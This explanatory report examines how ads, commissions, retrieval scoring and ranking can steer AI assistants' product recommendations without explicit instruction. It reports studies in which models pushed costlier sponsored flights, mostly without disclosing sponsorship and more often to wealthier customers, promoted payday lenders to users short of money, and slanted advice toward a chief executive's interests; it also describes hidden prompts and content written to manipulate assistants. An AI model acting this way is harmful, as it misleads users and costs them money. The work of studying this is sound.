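# How commercial incentives can steer AI assistants' rankings and recommendations without an explicit instruction

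## What commercial steering without an instruction means

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Claude are conversational products built around a language model, a program that generates text in reply to a request. People use them to write, look things up and decide what to buy. According to OpenAI's October 2026 announcement *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week, and over 100,000 advertisers have run campaigns on it.

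Companies that operate AI assistants have a stake in what users buy, since they may collect a fee when a user sees or clicks an ad, or a commission when a user buys. An operator could instruct the model to recommend a certain brand, but recommendations can also drift towards whatever earns money without such an instruction, because the language model is only one component of the product. Other components fetch the documents it works from, arrange the answer on the screen and place ads beside it. Staff then choose between new versions of the product, often while looking at revenue figures. Economists have debated a similar problem in web search for more than a decade, under the names search neutrality and self-preferencing.

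Steering is a change in what users see or choose that serves a commercial interest, compared with what they would have seen or chosen without that interest.

### One request, from question to checkout

Companies publish little about how their assistants handle a request such as "find me good headphones under $150", but the broad order of steps is known. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) describes it for two common designs. In one, the model answers from documents fetched by a search step. In the other, the model works as an agent that calls outside services and can act on the results.

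The assistant first has to interpret the request. The price limit is clear, but "good" could mean sound, comfort or battery life, and each interpretation suits some manufacturers better than others. An agent may also choose an outside service at this stage, such as one retailer's catalogue over another's. Qiu and Mei point out that this choice can exclude a competitor completely, whereas a search engine that demotes a competitor still leaves it somewhere on the page. Even before anyone pays, the operator can gain if the assistant replies with a question, since a longer conversation leaves more room for ads and more material to match them to. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) describes an answer about golf shoes in AI Mode, Google's conversational search product. The answer ended with questions about sizing and spikes, directly above four sponsored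 shoes. The screenshots don't show that the ads caused the questions.

The next step is retrieval, which fetches web pages or product records for the model to work from. Built In's *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* reports that ChatGPT cited only about 15 percent of the 548,534 pages it retrieved for 15,000 prompts, so much of the sorting happens out of the user's sight. The headphones left after retrieval and filtering form the candidate set, which is then ranked. A pair outside that set has little chance of being mentioned. Sellers near the top of the ranking gain sales. The operator also gains if it takes a commission or owns the shopping service that supplies the records. In Rijo's example, the sources under the answer were entries from Google's own product database.

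The model now writes an answer that names perhaps three pairs of headphones and gives reasons. The reasons matter commercially because an answer that emphasises noise cancelling will favour different headphones from one that emphasises durability. An operator funded by subscriptions makes its money at this step from users who like the answer enough to keep paying, so it has little to gain from favouring any particular pair.

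Laying out the screen is a separate job that includes deciding which pairs get a photograph, how large the price appears and where a click leads. In Rijo's example, clicking one of Google's source cards opened a product panel with more paid listings, so even a click on a source gave Google a chance to earn money.

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes the separate system that selects ads for ChatGPT. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its content) and uses them to find possible matches, while a language model trained for the purpose nominates candidates. An auction then chooses among them. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, an undated help page for advertisers, describes a relevance-weighted, second-price auction, in which a well-matched ad can beat a higher bid and the winner pays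 roughly what it took to beat the runner-up. OpenAI bills by view or by click and suggests that advertisers who pay by click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. Advertisers can also ask the system to aim for purchases. OpenAI promises that none of this influences the answer above the ad, which it calls answer independence.

The last step is checkout, where an operator could take a commission, but this has proved difficult. From November 2025 Walmart offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, OpenAI's system for buying inside ChatGPT. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reports that users completed purchases there at about a third of the rate they did when they clicked through to Walmart's own site. Walmart pulled out. By November 2026 OpenAI had dropped its checkout initiative and turned to helping users discover businesses and products,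 according to *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (EconoTimes, 2026). Two days after that report, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) announced a way for AI agents to pay on a user's behalf once the user approves, at first only for US subscribers to the expensive Pro plan.

Different sources of income create different incentives. Ad fees reward views and clicks, while commissions reward completed sales, and percentage commissions reward more expensive ones. Subscriptions reward keeping users. Although time spent isn't itself income, it creates more chances to show ads. One company can have several of these interests at once. For example, OpenAI shows ads on its Free and Go plans but not on its more expensive plans, so it can earn money in different ways from two people who ask about headphones in the same words.

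### Steering as a causal effect

Qiu and Mei treat commercial influence as a causal effect, in the sense that a medical trial gives to the effect of a drug. Their formula is:

effect = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences, and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. The intervention, π, is any commercial change to the process, whether or not a person made it, and ∅ means no such change. P is the probability that the assistant recommends x or that the user selects it. The word "do" means that the formula compares the system with and without the change. This comparison is needed because good headphones might rank high and sell well without any commercial change.

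In a hypothetical example, suppose an operator's retrieval system has come to favour products with high sales. This system, the intervention, includes a particular pair of headphones, x, in the candidate set in 75 percent of conversations. An otherwise identical system that orders products by fit to the request includes x in 55 percent. With either system, 40 percent of users choose x when it is in the set, and nobody chooses it otherwise. The probability of choosing x is therefore 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.30 with the intervention and 0.55 × 0.40 = 0.22 without it. The effect is 0.08, or 80 extra buyers for every 1,000 people who make the request.

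If the operator earns a $6 commission on x, those 80 sales bring in $480. Its gain is smaller, because most of those people would have bought something else. If they would all otherwise have bought pairs that paid a $4 commission, the operator gains $160.

The 40 percent was the same in both versions, and both the language model and the users treated x the same way. Someone who inspected only the model and its prompt would find no favouritism, because the whole effect arose one step earlier, in retrieval. Qiu and Mei separate the same two steps when they break the probability down into the chance that retrieval returns a given set of documents and the chance that x wins given those documents.

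The formula's weak point is its second term. Every assistant puts options in some order, so "without the intervention" has to mean a particular alternative, and the size of the effect depends on which one. If the comparison were an alphabetical list, on which 18 percent of users chose x, the same system would show an effect of 12 points rather than the 8 in the first comparison. A claim of steering therefore has to name its comparison to be complete. Qiu and Mei count choosing a neutral baseline among the field's open problems. They add that commercial framing is hard to tell from a model's ordinary biases, since both affect what an answer stresses and leaves out.

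### What makes it uninstructed

Steering is uninstructed when a model favours a seller or product without an instruction to do so from a prompt, rule or person. Examples are the easiest way to test this definition.

Suppose a company trains its ranking system on past purchases, and its engineers never mention a brand. The system learns to place whatever earlier users tended to buy near the top, so if heavily advertised headphones sold best during the training period, it will rank them higher. More users will end up with those headphones than if the system had been trained on how satisfied buyers were a month later, and an operator that takes a commission will earn more. This is steering without an instruction because nobody told the system to favour the headphones. It would count as instructed if an engineer added a line that moved one brand up, or if the brand paid for its place. A general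 term for expected revenue is a closer case. It still counts as uninstructed because it doesn't name a favourite, although whoever added it knew what it would reward.

A designer might enlarge the "buy" button only to help people with small phones, and the change involves no model. If the button grows on every product card, the change may favour no seller in particular, but it can still make users more likely to buy today instead of thinking it over. The x in the formula is then the action of buying now, which profits the operator. If the button grows only for shops that support checkout inside the assistant, the change also moves sales from other shops to those. In both cases, the comparison is with the same screen with the old button.

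The hardest case is a manager who approves whichever version of a product earns more, without asking why. Suppose the team runs an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares the results. Version B brings in more revenue per user, so the manager approves it. Perhaps B lists more expensive headphones first, though nobody designed it to and the team may not know that it does. The intervention here is the approval rule, and the right comparison is the version the manager would have approved without seeing the revenue figures. That version might well have been B, in which case the rule steered nobody. One approval may shift recommendations very little, but hundreds could shift them much more.

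The engineers wanted accurate predictions, the designer wanted a usable screen, and the manager wanted a good quarter, but the user faces the same kind of shift in each case. This is the main reason to define steering by its effect. A definition that required intent would exclude the ranker, because learned weights have no intentions, and it would let an operator answer every question about steering by sincerely saying that nobody meant it. Intent is also very hard to establish from outside a company, while an experiment can at least estimate an effect. Under this definition, a company that tries to push a product but changes nobody's choice has not steered anyone.

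The cause of steering still matters when choosing a remedy. Qiu and Mei distinguish paid advertising, a platform's preference for its own products, and manipulation by outsiders. All three can have similar observable effects, but Qiu and Mei would address the first with disclosure, the second with antitrust enforcement, and the third with better platform security.

One objection to this definition is that it includes a lot of good service, as Qiu and Mei concede. People have limited attention and too many headphones to choose from, so a system that finds a suitable pair helps them even if the operator makes money from it. A ranker trained on purchases may have learned what people like. OpenAI similarly argues that ads pay for free access and can show people products they would not otherwise have found.

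All of that can be true, so the word "steering" should not imply that users were helped or harmed. In the invented example, the formula gives 0.08 if 50 of the 80 extra buyers got headphones that suited them better than what they would have bought and 30 got a worse pair, and also if all 80 got a worse pair. Judging whether users gained requires other evidence, such as returns or later satisfaction. A benefit can't be assumed. Deda (2026), in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, found that 14 percent of the ads she collected were no closer in topic to the user's question than a randomly drawn ad, including one for clothing under a question about dating apps.

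### What the main assistants sell in late 2026

Qiu and Mei went through the companies' official documents and recorded what each assistant offered in May 2026.

| Assistant | Commercial features, May 2026 | Stated limits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Labelled ads below the answer on the Free and Go plans | Ads do not influence answers; dearer plans have no ads |
| Google AI Overviews (summaries on the search page) | Search and shopping ads above, below and in some markets inside the summary | Ads come from existing campaigns and the existing auction |
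| Microsoft Copilot | Ad block below the answer, matched to the whole conversation, with an "ad voice" that explains the link; checkout inside Copilot | Ads stay separate from the answer |
| Meta AI | Shopping mode; Meta may use AI chats to personalise ads across its platforms | No disclosed paid placement inside the chat |
| Perplexity | Product cards and direct purchase for US users | Advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products |
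| Claude | None | No sponsored links, advertiser influence or unsolicited product placement |

The entries for Copilot and Claude describe May 2026. Advertising has changed at other assistants, fastest at ChatGPT. OpenAI began a US test in February, described in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), and let users of the free plan turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day. By 31 August, ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By late October, ads covered 89 countries. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* introduced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with a business's own agent. At the end of October, Schwartz (2026) reported a wider standard ad and the opening of multi-image ads to all advertisers in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image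 Ads Expands, Expansion & More*.

On 20 May, Google's *A new generation of ads for the AI era of Search* (2026) announced tests of a format called Highlighted Answers in AI Mode, which is a separate product from AI Overviews. When AI Mode produces a list of recommendations, an ad labelled "Sponsored" can appear on that list. For the headphone request, a paid entry could appear among the recommended pairs, whereas ChatGPT's ad would appear below them. Google also said that it was adding checkout inside its special offers for participating shops. Google has a clear commercial reason for these changes. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors on 28 October that AI Mode earned less than ordinary search and that it would bring ads there to more users and more queries. The golf shoe ads appeared two weeks later, but they were not simply a response to the results, since Rijo notes that users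 had seen at least one of the formats in March.

Perplexity, by contrast, had begun phasing out ads a year and a half after introducing them, Modern Retail (2026) reported in April. Meta launched its Muse app in September, and within ten days it passed ChatGPT to reach first place in Apple's App Store. According to PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026), the next contest will be to persuade shoppers to trust an agent with their passwords and payment details.

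The largest study of ads in answers to shopping-related questions is Deda's, for the marketing software company SE Ranking. On 23 July 2026 it ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States and found that 25.94 percent of ChatGPT's answers came with an ad. An earlier run of the same prompts in AI Mode had given 29.45 percent. For technology prompts, the group that best fits headphones, both rates were about 29 percent. When ChatGPT showed an ad, it was always a single one below the answer, while most ads in AI Mode came in pairs. Robinson (2026), in *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses*, found a lower rate in June, about 13 percent of more than 400,000 responses, ranging from 6.7 percent for games to 17.8 percent for home and garden. The two studies used different sets of prompts, and SE Ranking chose its prompts for their commercial intent, so the gap need not mean that ads doubled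 in a month. Both studies come from companies that sell tools to marketers. The figures also date quickly, and the same prompt can bring up an ad in one session and none in the next.

Deda found ads on 28.69 percent of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64 percent in AI Mode. In February, OpenAI had said that ads could not appear near sensitive topics such as health or politics during its test. The ChatGPT figure does not prove that OpenAI broke this rule, because a commercial prompt that SE Ranking files under healthcare may not be sensitive by OpenAI's standard. But users do see ads beside some questions about health.

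Deda also checked whether advertisers appeared in the answers above their own ads. Their websites were among the cited sources in only 3.63 percent of cases in ChatGPT, compared with 11.53 percent in AI Mode. One would expect low overlap if paying for an ad did not also buy a place in the answer. But the ad business could still affect answers in other ways, which Deda's count cannot rule out because it does not include a version of ChatGPT without ads for comparison.

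## Three look-alikes: sponsor instructions, outside manipulation and inherited brand preference

When an assistant recommends a product that earns its operator money, commercial incentives may have steered it without an explicit instruction, but there are three other possible causes. The operator may have told the model to favour the product, the seller may have written web pages designed to make the model recommend it, or the model may have picked up a preference for the brand from its training data. The user sees the same recommendation in each case, so it is easy to mistake evidence of one cause for evidence of another.

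### Sponsor instructions

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when an operator asks them to favour sponsors. Each model acted as the assistant for a flight-booking site. Its system prompt, the operator's standing instructions that users don't normally see, named three sponsoring airlines, drawn at random for each trial. One version read, "Please prioritize displaying flights from the following sponsoring airlines". A customer then asked for a flight from New York to Mumbai, and the model had to suggest one of two. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $699. The paper calls the sponsored flight almost twice as expensive, but at those prices it would cost more than twice as much on average.

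The researchers tested 23 models, running 100 trials for each combination of model, customer type and level of reasoning. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Among the newer models, Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83 percent of trials, Qwen 3 Next in 70 percent, GPT-5.1 in 50 percent, Gemini 3 Pro in 37 percent and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28 percent. Two rewordings of the system prompt made no significant difference.

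On average, models recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed wealthy. They recommended it in 64.1 percent of trials when the prompt described the customer as, for example, a neurosurgeon, and in 48.6 percent when it described a warehouse or fast-food worker. The gap was 62 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 and 57 for Gemini 3 Pro, but only 2 for Claude 4.5 Opus. The paper gives conflicting rates for Gemini 3 Pro; the pair that fits its reported average is 65 percent for wealthier customers and 8 percent for poorer ones. Wealth may not explain the whole gap, because the two groups also had different reasons to travel. The wealthier customers wanted to see a concert or visit friends, while the poorer ones mostly had urgent trouble at home or at work.

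A follow-up experiment stated the customer's funds, from $400 to $200,000, and the site's commission, at 1, 10 or 20 percent of the ticket price. Wu and colleagues fitted the results to this equation:

P(sponsored) = σ(α + β · (cₙ − cₛ)/w + γ · r · cₛ)

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and the cheaper flight, w is the customer's wealth, r is the commission rate, and σ converts any number into a probability. The coefficient α measures a model's general tendency to recommend the sponsor, β its response to the customer's extra cost, and γ its response to the site's earnings. Most models responded to the customer's cost, but they responded less consistently to the commission. After the researchers put the two terms on comparable scales, β was 2.57 and γ was 0.01 for Gemini 3 Pro.

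In another test, a customer asked to book a particular airline that was not a sponsor, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning on still mentioned the sponsored flight in over 90 percent of trials. Across models, about 65 percent of the replies that mentioned a sponsored flight did not disclose the sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus, which did comparatively well on price, did not disclose it at least 95 percent of the time. In another scenario, a user was short of money, and the system prompt asked the model to promote two payday lenders, which make short-term loans at very high cost, if it believed this was necessary for the user's benefit. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never promoted them, while the other nine models in this test did so in at least 60 percent of trials.

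Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of trials and the OpenAI models in 53.0 percent. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1 to 20 percent changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80. That model followed the request to favour sponsors largely regardless of what the site would earn, which is some evidence, from one old model, against the idea that models pursue an operator's revenue without being asked to.

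The pattern is more reliable than the exact rates. A language model judged which flight each reply recommended, and the rate for the same 1,000 replies was 47, 65 or 71 percent depending on which of three judges was used. Maier and colleagues also report that their α for GPT-3.5, 0.81, closely matches the 0.86 in the original paper, but the two numbers seem to be on different scales. The 0.81 is a log-odds value, equivalent to a probability of 0.69, while the 0.86 appears to be a probability.

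Maier and colleagues then tested four short additions that an ordinary user could make to the request as a defence. The best one asked the assistant to list every flight in a neutral table and then pick the cheapest acceptable one. Sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0 percent with the open models and to zero with the OpenAI models. The paper's title credits the table, but that addition also told the model to choose by price. Asking for the cheapest acceptable flight without a table did nearly as well, at 2.4 and 6.5 percent, and no version asked for a table alone. A table also can't include a flight that the model never received. Asking the assistant to act as an independent adviser was much less effective, at 20.1 and 16.5 percent.

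Maier and colleagues make an exception for harmful products. They argue that price comparison can't protect people in financial distress, who can't shop around, but they did not try the table prompt in the payday loan trials. The two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender in all 200 of these trials, and the open models did so in 958 of 1,000. These counts came from a keyword search that also caught replies advising against such loans. The researchers checked 30 replies by hand and put the overcount below 2 percent, but 30 replies are too few to establish that.

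Many models, then, will follow an operator's request even when it costs the customer more, and they differ so much that each needs its own test. These experiments show what could happen if a booking site added a sponsor line to its own assistant, but not that any deployed assistant steers users. The researchers wrote the sponsor line themselves and gave it to models that had two flights to choose from and no search step, ad system or product cards. The results are also not evidence of whether OpenAI keeps its promise of answer independence.

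The boundary is less clear when a prompt states a goal but names no favourite. In *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), system prompts that told eight models to maximise profit shifted their judgement of ambiguous safety warnings by 6.8 percentage points, although the prompts never told them to ignore safety. In *Loyalty Capture* (2026), models had no such goal but reported to a fictional company's chief executive. They slanted their investment recommendations towards that person's own interests, despite explicit instructions to be objective. Neither experiment involved shopping. If a general profit goal shifted product recommendations in the same way, it would count as uninstructed steering, like a general revenue term in a ranking system.

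### Outside manipulation

Sellers can influence an assistant without the operator's help. Generative engine optimisation is writing web content so that AI assistants will fetch it, cite it and recommend what it describes, much as search engine optimisation aims for a high place in Google's results. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example in which a user asks ChatGPT for the best office chair, and a retailer called ErgoChair has hired a firm to get its chairs into the answer.

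The firm's text first has to get through retrieval, so some passages imitate the questions that people are likely to ask. Once the model is reading the page, other passages have to improve the chair's place in the answer, for instance with statistics or endorsements. Wen and colleagues express the two goals as averages to maximise:

E[Sim(q, b)] and E[U(q, t; C(q))]

Here q is a question someone might ask about the product t, b is a passage that imitates that question, and Sim is the search system's similarity score. C(q) is the set of pages the model reads, U is the change in the product's rank or exposure in the answer, and E is the average over likely questions. C(q) holds only a fixed number of pages, so a slightly better match can be enough to get a page included. Firms that sell this service post material on sites that assistants often cite, such as Reddit, then repeatedly question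 live assistants and adjust what they post.

Much of what sellers do to influence AI assistants is harmless. For example, a manufacturer that publishes accurate measurements of its chairs makes them easier to compare. Other sellers invent statistics or hide commands in a page. Wen and colleagues cite a Microsoft report about hidden prompts in "Summarize with AI" links, meant to make assistants recommend particular companies. They also cite a 2026 incident in China in which models allegedly recommended fictitious or low-quality products.

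The operator need not gain from this. ErgoChair gets the sale and the firm gets its fee, while OpenAI may gain nothing and end up with a less reliable product. An experiment in *Toolflation* (2026) gives an idea of how much reliability can suffer. AI agents wrote descriptions of the software tools they were selling, and another agent, Claude Code, chose among the tools to answer questions. When the sellers ran on Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Code succeeded on 41 percent of questions, although nobody had told the sellers to exaggerate. It succeeded on 94 percent once the researchers told the sellers to describe only what each tool returned. When the sellers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, it succeeded on 92 percent even without that instruction.

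Outside manipulation can also hurt the sellers who use it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes earlier work in which specially written pages made live search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its competitors'. As more sellers did this, recommendation rates fell for all products.

Outside manipulation can still lead to uninstructed steering. An operator that takes a commission on every sale has less reason to remove misleading pages that sell well. It might drop a filter against such pages if an A/B test showed that the filter reduced revenue. This is an argument from incentives, since none of these studies observed an operator doing it.

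### Inherited brand preference

A model asked for headphones may name a famous brand because that name came up often in its training text. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, isolated this kind of preference with skincare products. They gave GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten products with the same price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients. One product came from a real brand, such as CeraVe, and the other nine had invented brand names. The models picked the real brand in all 670 valid trials, while an impartial model would pick it about a tenth of the time.

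However, the preference was easy to overcome. An invented brand with better specifications won about 97 percent of direct comparisons. Chu and Hou estimate that a rating advantage of 0.075 stars is enough for an unknown brand to win half the time, a figure they interpolated between no advantage and the smallest one they tested. At that smallest advantage, Claude switched least often, choosing the invented brand 22 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for Gemini and 92 percent for GPT-4o mini. In a larger test that varied several factors at once, specifications explained 82.4 percent of the variation in ranking, position in the list 6.5 percent and brand 1.2 percent. The brand name mostly works as a tiebreaker, which still matters in a market where many products are nearly alike.

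Since the facts in the prompt were the same, the preference almost certainly came from what the models had learned, or not learned, about the names. Such a preference can be reasonable, since a shopper with nothing else to go on might also trust a familiar brand over an unknown one. It also doesn't require a commercial motive. Claude carried no ads or sponsored links in May 2026, yet Anthropic's model chose the real brand in all 224 of its trials. The preference is commercial steering only if it would be weaker without someone's commercial interest. Trained-in leanings also extend beyond brands. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that models steer advice towards their own opinions even without a sponsor, for example on which of two software designs a small team should use.

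Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, examined how brands fare when models can search the web. They put 215 commercial questions to OpenAI and Anthropic models in about 37,000 runs and tracked 533 brands, which they had sorted into five tiers of prominence. The authors work at Unusual, a company that advises on marketing to AI. In the table, a brand "surfaces" if it turns up in the model's search. The per-question surfacing rates are for Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, and the last column gives the range across four model settings.

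| Tier | Examples | Surfaced, per relevant question | Brands that never surfaced in any run | Recommended once surfaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category leaders | Salesforce, HubSpot | 77% | 0% | 25–41% |
| Established challengers | Pipedrive, Trello | 60% | 0% | 37–52% |
| Mid-market | Copper, Sentry | 23% | 12% | 34–40% |
| Specialists | Logz.io, Wrike | 8% | 48% | 25–36% |
| Regional players | Pennylane, BrightPay | 3% | 52% | 13–26% |

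More prominent brands were far more likely to surface, but prominence mattered much less once a brand had surfaced. Specialists that surfaced were recommended nearly as often as category leaders, and established challengers did better than both. The few specialists that surfaced may have suited the question unusually well, so the models may still have favoured famous names. But search seems to account for much of the gap. Sixty percent of the specialists that surfaced did so only when the researchers replaced OpenAI's and Anthropic's own search tools with outside ones.

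The audit can't isolate the effect of training text, because prominent brands also have more web pages about them and may have better products. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026), which sorted brands into similar tiers, warns that such tiers do not prove that prominence causes citation. Chu and Hou's experiments are better evidence on training, but one of their small tests also shows how much retrieval matters. Their search step ranked the real brand 8.5th out of ten on average. The models never recommended that brand when the search step passed them only five products, but always did when it passed all ten.

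Sellers can exploit the weakness of the models' preference for real brands. Chu and Hou added claims of scientific backing, such as a made-up clinical trial, to one invented brand's description and kept the specifications equal. The models then recommended that brand over the real one in 73.3 percent of trials, an effect Chu and Hou equate to an extra 0.17 stars. When all nine invented brands made such claims, the models recommended the real brand 93.8 percent of the time. Invented brands that kept a plain description while competitors made these claims received no recommendations in 1,414 trials.

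### Telling the causes apart

A single answer is weak evidence of what caused it, partly because answers vary so much. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, collected 1,536 responses to product questions. ChatGPT stated a first-person preference in 79 percent of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7 percent for Gemini and 2 percent for Google's AI Overviews. But the products often changed when the researchers repeated a request. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026) therefore treats each answer as one sample of how likely a brand is to appear, and recommends asking the same questions repeatedly.

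With enough repetitions, the signs below could help separate the causes. They follow from how each cause works, and none is conclusive alone. Most of the tests in the last column need the operator's cooperation.

| Cause | Sign visible from outside | Test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Uninstructed steering | The assistant favours whatever pays its operator, across many sellers, but the bare model does not | Replace the ranking or layout with one chosen without revenue data |
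| Sponsor instruction | Favourites change when sponsorship deals change, and differ between sites that use the same model | Delete the sponsor line from the system prompt |
| Outside manipulation | Answers repeat claims from a seller's pages, including at other assistants that read those pages | Replace the pages with plain facts |
| Inherited preference | The model names the brand with search switched off, even where the operator earns nothing from it | Replace the real name with an invented one and keep the facts |

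These signs would not settle every case. In an example from May 2026 that Chu and Hou show, a user asked ChatGPT for the best face moisturiser. It named a CeraVe cream "Best overall" and showed a product card with 4.8 stars, about 186,900 reviews and Ulta Beauty among the merchants. Inherited preference could explain this, since the three models in their study always included CeraVe when asked in English for their top five moisturiser brands. But the system that chose the card may also favour products that sell well, and a marketing firm may have produced some of the pages behind the answer. Users also cannot inspect the system prompt to rule out a sponsor instruction. Or CeraVe may be a good choice for most people.

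Testing the bare model would not resolve this, because it already favours CeraVe. If the ranking system also boosted the cream, an outsider could not tell from the answer, since CeraVe might well have come first anyway.

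## How retrieval order limits what an assistant can recommend

In the audit of 533 brands described above, specialist brands fell behind mostly during the search, before the model compared any products. What an assistant can recommend therefore depends heavily on how retrieval scores results and where it cuts them off.

### From a request to the text the model reads

Retrieval starts when software rewrites a request such as "find me good headphones under $150" into one or more search queries. If a query is "best wireless headphones under $150", a wired pair is less likely to appear. A query can also limit the search to named websites. Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, reports a finding by Promptwatch, a company that tracks assistants' answers, that ChatGPT had begun to do this much more often. Dejan, which collects similar data, says Promptwatch's figures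 jumped from 0.37 to 16.8 percent of queries on 8 August 2026. Dejan's own 196,692 queries showed no jump, and only 0.14 percent of those from August named a site. The two firms use different kinds of prompts, which Dejan thinks may explain the difference.

The search system then scores the pages or product records in its index, mainly by how well they match the query, and keeps the k items with the highest scores. A slower, more thorough model may rerank those items, but it can't bring back anything the cut-off removed. Finally, software copies some of the text from the remaining items into the prompt, and the assistant's language model uses it to write the answer.

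*What ChatGPT pulls, what it shows, what it cites* (2026), by the search consultancy RESONEO, estimates how many queries and pages ChatGPT uses per answer. The estimates come from the data that ChatGPT sent to users in about 1,250 answers in July 2026, not from OpenAI's documents. The median answer on the free plan used one query and 11 pages. On paid plans, in the slower "thinking" mode, the median was six queries and 100 pages.

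ChatGPT retrieved about 58,000 addresses but opened only 760 of the pages. For the rest, the model had only a title, an address and a short extract. In OpenAI's own index, the extract is usually about 200 characters from the start of the page, and it stays the same whatever the user asks. If a reviewer reports the headphones' battery life in the fifth paragraph, the model will probably not see it.

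### What happens below the cut-off

Qiu and Mei write the chance that an assistant recommends a product as a sum over everything that retrieval might return:

P(x | u, q, s) = Σ_D P(x | u, D, q) · P(D | q, s)

As before, x is a product, u is the user's preferences, q is the query, s is the scoring function, and D is one possible set of retrieved documents. P(D | q, s) is the chance that retrieval returns D, and P(x | u, D, q) is the chance that the model recommends x after reading D. Qiu and Mei intend s to include advertisers' bids, but the equation works for any commercial term in the score. Such a term changes only P(D | q, s), so it can alter recommendations even if the model treats everything it reads fairly. An auditor would need the index or the scores to detect it, and outsiders can rarely see either.

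If the retrieved documents contain nothing about a product, the model can recommend it only if it learned about it in training. In *Navigating the Shift* (2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how often GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, does this. They gave it extracts from a web search and asked it to rank well-known products, such as SUVs. On average, 16 percent of the names in its rankings appeared in none of the extracts. The figure was 3 percent for Honda and 73 percent for Infiniti.

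A model's memory is less help to sellers that few people write about. When Chen and colleagues swapped two names throughout the extracts the model read, entries moved by an average of 2.6 places for popular topics and 4.6 for niche ones, such as family lawyers in Toronto. The model relied more on the extracts for niche topics, so a lawyer whom the search missed would have had little chance of a mention.

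Retrieval order doesn't limit recommendations when an assistant answers without searching. Semrush, a marketing software company, found that the share of ChatGPT sessions that used search varied between 15 and 66.3 percent, according to MediaPost. Many of the sessions without search presumably had nothing to do with shopping.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant's index holds four pairs of headphones, and the assistant retrieves only the three with the highest scores (k = 3). Each pair's score is its relevance plus twice its predicted conversion, the estimated chance that a user who sees the pair will buy it.

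| Headphones | Relevance | Predicted conversion | Score | Kept on relevance alone | Kept with conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.84 | Yes | No |
| B | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.76 | 0.06 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| D | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.90 | No | Yes |

The conversion term moves D from last place to first and removes A, the best match for the request, from the results. The model can then truthfully describe B as the most relevant pair it found. If the model would have recommended A half the time after reading about it, the conversion term has lowered A's chance of being recommended from 0.5 to zero.

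Although the formula includes no fee, ranking by predicted conversion gives the same order as ranking by expected commission if the operator earns the same commission on every pair. The operator would benefit even if the engineers added the conversion term only to make the results more useful.

The change can also be abrupt. With a weight of 0.9 on conversion instead of 2, A would come second, but at 1.1 it would come last and drop out. A team that raised the weight slightly and saw sales improve might never notice that the best match was missing.

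### Purchase data and checkout

OpenAI has published many of the factors that it uses to order products, but not how much each one counts.

Merchants can supply purchase data that may affect ChatGPT's rankings. They do this through a product feed, a regularly updated file of what they sell, which they can send to OpenAI. OpenAI states in *Agentic Commerce*, its documentation for merchants, that reviews and "performance signals" in a feed improve ranking. One of these signals is a popularity score. The company commercetools, which makes software for online shops, tells merchants that they can calculate the score from sales data, and Search Engine Land warns that merchants could inflate it. Merchants can also report return rates, which could lower the ranking of products that people buy and regret. ChatGPT's ranking may also learn from its users' clicks and purchases, but that is conjecture.

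For a time, checkout inside the chat was a documented factor in how ChatGPT ranked merchants. OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) introduced Instant Checkout, for which merchants paid a small fee on each sale. OpenAI wrote that product results were "ranked purely on relevance to the user" and that items with Instant Checkout were "not preferred". However, when several merchants sold the same product, their order depended on availability, price, quality, whether the merchant was the primary seller, and whether it had enabled Instant Checkout. On this account, Instant Checkout could not lift one product above another, but it could affect which shop made the sale and whether OpenAI earned a fee.

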